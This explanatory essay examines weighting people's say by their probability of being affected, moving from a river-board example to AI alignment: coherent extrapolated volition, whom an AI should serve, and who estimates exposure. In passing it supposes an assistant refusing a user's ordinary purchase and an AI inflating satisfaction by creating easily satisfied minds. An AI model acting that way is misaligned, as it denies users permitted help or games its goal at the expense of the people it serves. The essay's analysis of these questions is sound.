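Bart loses nothing overall by dying earlier than Art, and his vote is heavier while he is young. The same budget would give young men slightly heavier votes than young women. Equal voting does worse by this measure, because Art would vote five times and Bart only four.

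But the scheme works exactly only if officials know in the first election when Bart will die. If they use group averages, people who die unexpectedly young will leave votes unused. The scheme also gives up strict proportion, because Art gets fewer votes than Bart in the first election despite having more at stake. Angell and Huseby had rejected equal lifetime power for this reason, and Angell does not resolve the disagreement in the later paper.

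Angell's second reply is that officials could also treat poverty as a sign that someone will be affected. Poor people can't easily buy private schooling or health care when the state cuts its own, so they have more to lose. Counting poverty could restore the votes that poor people lose through a shorter life expectancy, and it would generally also favour young people, since wealth tends to grow with age. This is a good reply if votes are weighted by stakes, but if they are weighted by probability alone, it works only where poverty makes people more *likely* to be affected, not where it merely makes the effect worse.

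Race is the hardest case. Black Americans die younger on average than white Americans, so an accurate forecast based on race would generally give Black Americans less voting weight on policies whose effects are far off. Bengtson and Albertsen argue that young people have no reason to look down on older people for having less voting weight, because the young can expect to be in the same position one day.

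That reassurance doesn't extend to race, since white voters will not become Black as they get older. The objection that unequal votes insult people is therefore especially strong here. Bengtson and Albertsen also note that a group with inferior social standing may have a claim to *heavier* votes. So there are good reasons to forbid officials from using race, however much it improved their predictions. Because these reasons come from a view about equality rather than from the death rates, officials are making a partly moral choice when they decide which facts to use in estimating someone's probability.

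### Who settles disputed estimates

Whelan's regress starts at this stage, because holding a vote on who is affected would first require deciding who could vote on that question. Whelan therefore called the all-affected principle a logical as well as a procedural impossibility.

Arrhenius answers that Whelan assumes what needs proving, that a vote has to settle who is affected. Arrhenius writes that "it is an epistemic question, not a practical political one", to be answered by weighing evidence and arguments. For comparison, utilitarians think the right policy is the one that produces the most well-being, but none has suggested using the utilitarian principle to decide what well-being *is*. Arrhenius adds that if a principle could justifiably be put into practice only after democratic approval, nobody could justifiably introduce democracy in a country that lacked it.

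Another of Arrhenius's examples suggests that a vote about voting might not change much. Option A gives one unit each to two people and nothing to a third, while option B gives one unit to the third and nothing to the other two. Each person has one unit at stake, so they should have equal votes. If they first vote on how one of them must vote, and that person's vote is decisive, the first vote is also a choice between A and B. Each person has the same amount at stake in both votes, so the weights are the same. This answers the worry that each vote would need a new electorate, but it assumes that everyone already knows the stakes, which the river board is trying to find out.

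Arrhenius successfully answers the charge that the principle is logically impossible. An embankment can affect people whether or not anyone has voted on it. But a river board still needs rules about who decides the probabilities, because it can't wait for the evidence to convince everybody.

Arrhenius also concedes that reasonable people will disagree about which effects are relevant. One might hold a vote on the definition and use the result in all later decisions. Intuitively, everyone should be included in that vote, which is impossible in practice but could serve as an ideal to approximate. The same kind of vote seems right for the moral questions in estimating probabilities, such as whether to take sex or race into account, but it would be a poor way to estimate how high the river will rise.

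Even a purely factual disagreement can decide who wins. Suppose two equally qualified hydrologists study the embankment. One gives each villager a 0.2 chance of being flooded, and the other says 0.6. The whole village wants the embankment because it would protect the fields, but the hamlet and the town, which have 200 votes between them, oppose it.

| Villager's probability | Village's votes for | Votes against | Result |
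|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (first hydrologist) | 100 | 200 | Rejected |
| 0.6 (second hydrologist) | 300 | 200 | Approved |
| 0.4 (average of the two) | 200 | 200 | Tie |

The board could average the estimates, but the number of votes would depend on which average it used. If the hydrologists put a town resident's chance at 0.001 and 0.01, the ordinary average gives the town 110 votes, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) gives it 63. Both methods are respectable, and the evidence about the river is no reason to prefer either.

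When two experts disagree about the probabilities, the board can count the ballots under each expert's weights. If both counts give the same result, the board can ignore the disagreement. If they differ, it needs a tie-breaking rule that it adopted before anyone saw the ballots, or the dispute about probabilities will become a dispute about who should win.

Estimators who gain from the answer are a more serious threat, because they can mislead without lying. An expert working for the owner of the house on low ground could cite the 50% flooding rate for low-lying homes, while an expert working for the other side could cite the 5% rate for raised homes. Both rates are accurate, so checking the data would not expose the bias, which comes from which group of homes each expert chose.

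Penalties for bad forecasts help only a little. If the board rejects the embankment, nobody will learn how many homes it would have flooded. If the board builds it and the village stays dry, that hardly shows whether 0.2 or 0.6 was the better estimate. Nobody can fully check the coastal defence plan's estimates for thirty years, and by then the officials who made them will have retired.

Estimates made for another purpose are safer to use. The Social Security Administration produces its life table to manage the finances of a pension system, so nobody has had a reason to adjust it to gain voting power. Flood insurers lose money if their prices are too low and customers if they are too high, but those prices reflect the size of a loss as well as its probability. Once votes depend on any of these numbers, interest groups have a new reason to influence them.

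For new risks, there may be no existing estimates to borrow. The board could then hire estimators from another river valley, require them to choose their reference classes before seeing how these would divide the votes, and let residents appeal against factual mistakes. If the board wanted the embankment, its choice of estimators would be suspect, so the hamlet, the village and the town could each have an equal right to veto candidates. Nobody would need to know the probabilities to set up these vetoes, but somebody would first have to decide where the boundaries between the three groups lie.

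## Who would estimate the probabilities for an AI system's values

Unlike a river board, which decides one question at a time, an AI system can make millions of decisions, and its designers have to settle whose values it will serve before it makes any of them. If people should count in proportion to their probability of being affected, someone has to estimate that probability for everyone the system might affect, including people who have never heard of it.

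### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan for an AI that serves people's idealized values is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

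In a simple example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. In harder cases, the AI would have to predict how someone's moral views would change after years of learning and discussion.

The AI would act only where these idealized wishes agree. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings.

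Yudkowsky thought that under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%. He also thought that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. CEV gives some weight to how much people care about an outcome, but none to how likely the AI is to affect them.

### Whose wishes the AI would extrapolate

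An AI's extrapolation base is the group of people whose idealized wishes it works out and serves. Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive. He thought that programmers have no right to a larger vote than anyone else, and that people have less reason to fight over an AI that serves them all. Mistakes would also be easier to correct, since the idealized majority could later vote, for example, to admit chimpanzees.

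In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed hard cases for the extrapolation base, including fetuses, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. He suggested that one option is to start with all living adults and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to expand the base. Those left out would not necessarily suffer, because the people in the base might care about them. But if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous group in the base could block protection for animals or digital minds.

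These arguments rely very little on who will be affected. Arbital leaves out the dead mainly because "the people who are still alive" is a simple group to agree on, and because the dead will not come back to complain. It leaves out animals partly because including them could be an irreversible mistake. It comes closest to the all-affected principle when it includes infants and uncontacted tribes, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, but so will people not yet born and many animals.

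In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes that an AI extrapolate the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. If an AI extrapolated only men's wishes, women would count only as much as idealized men cared about them. Moret argues that extrapolating only human wishes puts animals and digital minds in the same position.

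### What probability weights would change

Suppose a company builds an AI system to ration electricity during shortages, and wants it to act on the idealized values of the people it may affect. The company first tries the system in one city, then uses it to run the national grid, and finally a grid that also supplies a neighbouring country. The table uses the choice-situation reading of p, and the numbers are invented.

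| Group | People | Trial: p | Trial: share | National grid: p | National grid: share | Shared grid: p | Shared grid: share | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 100,000 | 0.9 | 63% | 0.95 | 5% | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| Rest of the country | 900,000 | 0.05 | 31% | 0.9 | 45% | 0.98 | 9% | 9% |
| Neighbouring country | 9,000,000 | 0.001 | 6% | 0.1 | 50% | 0.95 | 90% | 90% |

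During the trial, each city resident has 900 times the weight of someone in the neighbouring country. With the shared grid, the difference is 4%. Weights approach equality as a system's reach grows because no probability can be higher than 1. If everyone's probability is at least 0.9, nobody can have more than about 1.11 (1/0.9) times anyone else's weight.

For a superintelligence that is almost certain to affect everyone alive, probability weighting gives nearly the same result as equal weights. It makes a large difference only for systems with a limited reach, such as the one in the city trial, where equal weights would give 90% of the say to people the trial will almost certainly never affect.

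Nobody appears to have proposed weighting the extrapolation base this way. A commenter on Arbital lists other possibilities, such as equal weight for all humans who have ever lived, or weight by current influence. They suggest that if the aim is to avoid conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to oppose the project. That would favour researchers, investors and regulators, who could do the most to stop it, rather than the people most exposed to it.

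Yudkowsky strongly disliked weighting people by wisdom or kindness. He wrote that if programmers defined those qualities, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". Whoever estimates the probabilities could be doing the same. He would start with equal weights and let everyone's extrapolated wishes decide whether to adopt unequal ones. This stops Whelan's regress because nobody votes on the starting weights.

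Equal weights are harder to defend once the base includes beings who may never exist. Under probability weighting, a trillion possible digital minds, each with a 1% chance of existing and being sentient, would have 10 billion votes, more than all living humans would have. The AI could also raise that 1% by creating the minds.

Moret warns that an AI told to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts could create huge numbers of easily satisfied minds. Suppose it can satisfy only half the wishes of eight billion people. If it adds 72 billion minds whose wishes it can satisfy completely, average satisfaction rises from 50% to 95%, although no human is better off. Moret would instead have the AI serve only the beings who exist at each moment, including new ones once they exist. This removes the incentive to create such minds, but it gives future beings no say in whether they will exist or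 what kind of life they will start with.

### The developer

A developer usually knows more than any outsider about what its system can do and where it plans to sell it. It may know much less about people who are affected by the system but never use it, such as patients whose doctors write clinical notes with a language model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses this example and acknowledges that listing all such people can seem impossible. It gives no formula for deciding whom to prioritize, but suggests asking who is most likely to be harmed and who has been left out of design decisions.

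*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorted real incidents by who suffered the harm. Harms to autonomy, the most common kind, fell on people or organisations other than the user in all but one case. Political and economic harms fell on society in all but one case. Only damage to reputations tended to fall on those using or running the system. A developer that estimated exposure from its list of customers would therefore miss most of the people harmed. Incident records can help the developer find these people, but it can't calculate probabilities from the records because they don't show how many similar people escaped harm.

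Developers also have a reason to give low estimates for people who are likely to object. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes the companies and users on whose behalf an AI system acts from the people it affects. LaCroix's example is predictive policing based on biased arrest records, where the communities most affected are the least able to get the system corrected. If the developer also sets the voting weights, these communities may be unable to get those corrected either.

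Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act gives part of this job to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. The article covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Before they first use most kinds of high-risk system, they must identify the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected". They must also describe the specific risks to those groups, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to a regulator.

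This duty was due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the systems that Article 27 covers.

A deployer often knows the local circumstances better than the developer, as a bank knows who applies for its loans. But Article 27 requires deployers only to list the groups likely to be affected, not to estimate a probability for each, and it sets no numerical threshold for "likely". It also gives those groups no right to take part. The Act's preamble says only that deployers could involve the groups' representatives where appropriate, which is much weaker than the right to comment under the Aarhus Convention.

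### The AI system itself

An AI system could estimate exposure for millions of people individually, which no committee could do. Researchers already use language models for the simpler job of listing who might be affected. *ECHO* (2025) describes a method in which people give a model a worked example about bank loans and then ask it about another system. For a system that screens job applicants, the model listed applicants' families, labour unions and society at large. Such a list is useful for reminding developers of people they might forget, but "society at large" includes everybody and doesn't show who is more exposed.

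Such lists can also vary from one attempt to the next. *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025) had ChatGPT list the stakeholders in a space mission in 25 separate conversations, and compared its answers with a reference list. ChatGPT named about seven correct stakeholders on average, but only NASA's administration and mission operations appeared every time. It always left out environmental factors and external systems, even though the prompt said that these could count. AI has improved a lot since then, so current models may do much better, but repeating the question is still an easy way to find out how stable an estimate is.

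A more capable model may still favour some groups over others. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) asked each of two versions of the Llama model to rank five groups with a stake in business decisions, 50 times per scenario. The base version, without alignment training, favoured shareholders. The version with that training reversed the order, but its priorities were no more equal.

The study turned each ranking into weights, with five points for the top group, four for the next and so on down to one. The top group gets 5/15, or 33%, of the weight, and the bottom group gets 7%. Reversing the ranking swaps these two groups' weights but doesn't change the gap between them. The models were ranking priorities, not estimating probabilities, but training that changes whom a model favours might also change whom it considers likely to be affected, and the company doing the training might not notice.

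A deeper difficulty is that the AI's estimate depends on what it will do, which depends on whose values it serves. Suppose the electricity system can deal with a shortage by cutting off either the city or the neighbouring country. It will cut off the group it doesn't serve, but on the outcome reading that is the group it should have served. This is the same circularity as in the case of the dump and the two towns, except that here the AI both makes the forecast and decides what to do.

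As before, comparing the options with one another removes the circularity, but only if somebody else has listed the options. An AI with broad powers finds its own options, and its goals determine which ones it looks for. A system that serves only the city may never look for a plan that spares the neighbours. If every plan it considers would cut the neighbours off for equally long, they lose their say, like the Mexicans in the nuclear test example.

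Yudkowsky noticed a related problem with CEV, which has to predict a future that its own output would largely shape. He was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion. He thought a definition could be improved in repeated steps until it stopped changing, but such a fixed point may be unfair, and there may be several.

Designers could reduce the problem by having a separate system estimate the probabilities from a fixed list of possible actions, before the main system starts work. They could also follow Yudkowsky's rule that when people's wishes are too hard to predict, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing. An electricity system could apply the same rule to voting weights by stopping for human review whenever a plausible change in the estimates would change its decision.

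### An outside panel

A panel of independent forecasters has no product to sell and can publish its reasoning. But even skilled forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

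Those forecasts were about what AI could do, not whom it would affect. If a panel underestimated everyone's chance of being affected by the same factor, each group would still have the right share of the votes. But a panel that expects AI to spread slowly will probably make its largest errors about the people furthest away. If it sets the weights for a city trial and the system is soon running the national grid, the city keeps 63% of the votes when it should have 5%. The panel would need to revise its estimates often, perhaps every time the system gained a new power or market.

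Whoever estimates the probabilities could ask the developer for evidence about its plans and the system's capabilities, without letting the developer choose the final numbers.

Independence is of little use if the developer can ignore the result. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, distinguish levels of power that a company or government can hand over to a democratic process. At level 1 the process only gives advice. At level 2 its decision takes effect unless the company uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto it, and at level 3 the decision is binding. At level 4 agreed conditions automatically trigger binding decisions, and at level 5 the democratic system also controls when and how such processes run.

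A panel that sets voting weights would need at least level 3 to protect people whom the developer would prefer to leave out. But Ovadya and colleagues treat the participating population as an input to the process, so somebody has to choose it beforehand. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, for example, Anthropic asked a roughly representative sample of the US public to propose and judge principles for an AI model, and later used one of the resulting clauses to train a model it released. The sample did not include people in the many other countries where Anthropic's models are used.

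### People declaring their own exposure

People know things about themselves that no panel can easily find out, such as whether a power cut would stop a ventilator they rely on at home. They are less likely to know what an AI system can do. Someone whose bank uses AI to screen loans may not realise it, and infants and uncontacted tribes cannot declare anything.

They would also have a reason to exaggerate. If everyone in the neighbouring country declared a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001 during the city trial, their share of the say would rise from 6% to 87%, and honest people elsewhere would lose most of theirs. Officials could check facts such as where people live and what medical equipment they own, but not a number they had made up. It would therefore be safer to ask people for the facts and let someone else calculate the probability, as in the conference proposal for confidential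 profiles.

Giving people a limited budget of influence would discourage exaggeration. Arbital suggests that CEV might use a version of Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which participants can spend much of their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. People who care strongly about animals could then protect them even if most of humanity were indifferent. This resembles Goodin and Tanasoca's fixed budget of votes.

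The idea works even better for idealized people, because they would know everything the AI knows, including how likely it is to affect them. But the AI itself would work out what they know and want. If it underestimated someone's chance of being affected, it would probably give that person's idealized self the same mistaken belief.

The outcome if bargaining fails also matters. In a note added in 2023, Arbital accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to letting a randomly chosen person decide everything in that case. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The draw is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, which is worse than getting nothing. They would do better to hand over all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create the hell. For the same reason, drawing a single ballot, as the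 river board could, would be dangerous with a superintelligence.

Since the four estimators have different weaknesses, a developer could divide the work among them. It could disclose the system's planned uses and powers, and have several AI models draft a list of people who might be affected. An outside panel could then estimate the probabilities, and residents could correct the facts about themselves. The process might end with a check like the "Last Judge" in Yudkowsky's proposal, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. A developer that could reject a set of weights but not rewrite it would have much less opportunity to favour its customers. It could still reject every set it disliked, unless the rules limited the number of rejections.

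### Democratic alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right values, have increasingly asked whose values those are. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that because people disagree about morality, the main task is to find fair principles for AI rather than true ones. Even if an AI learns values from people's behaviour, someone still has to decide whose behaviour it should learn from.

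Many researchers say that the people affected should decide. *Democratising AI* (2023) holds that decisions about AI should reflect the will of the people they affect. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone affected as a stakeholder, a group that will often include the general public. They want collective decisions at every stage of development, starting with whether to build the system.

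Bachmann and colleagues also say that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and that a deliberative council with expert advisers might set these weights. This fits well with probability weighting, because people who live beside a data centre may be very likely to be affected by the choice of a model that uses more electricity, but no more likely than anyone else to be affected by how workers label its training data. The council would still need an estimate of how likely each group is to be affected at every stage.

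Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, are more cautious about letting the people affected decide. They compare it with letting ethics experts choose the values. Because even the experts disagree, nobody can show that any particular set of values is correct, and democratic approval is supposed to provide the missing justification. But any democratic procedure also relies on values, such as equality between voters, that some of the people affected might reject.

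They also question whether an AI that follows other people's values necessarily coerces its users. If an assistant refuses to buy meat, a user who can easily switch to another assistant can still buy it. Keeping several differently aligned systems available might therefore protect users without any vote. This is a good answer for users but does little for everyone else. A patient can't switch off the doctor's note-taking software, and someone in the neighbouring country can't choose a different AI to run the grid. The case for a say is therefore stronger for people who are affected by an AI they didn't choose to use, who are also the hardest for developers to identify.

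Steingrüber and Baum conclude that some combination of expert judgment and public participation may work best. For probability weights, the natural division is for experts to estimate how likely each effect is and the public to decide which effects count.

Designers could also directly limit the harm to each person, so that the weights matter less. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows how an AI can maximize total welfare while keeping the harm to any individual or group below a set limit, if people's preferences can be expressed as weighted sums of a fixed set of features. The paper illustrates its methods with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

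For the electricity system, the limit might be that nobody loses power for more than four hours a day. People in the neighbouring country would have that protection even though each had only a thousandth of a vote. Somebody would still have to choose the number of hours and decide whether the limit also rules out a small risk of a much longer blackout.
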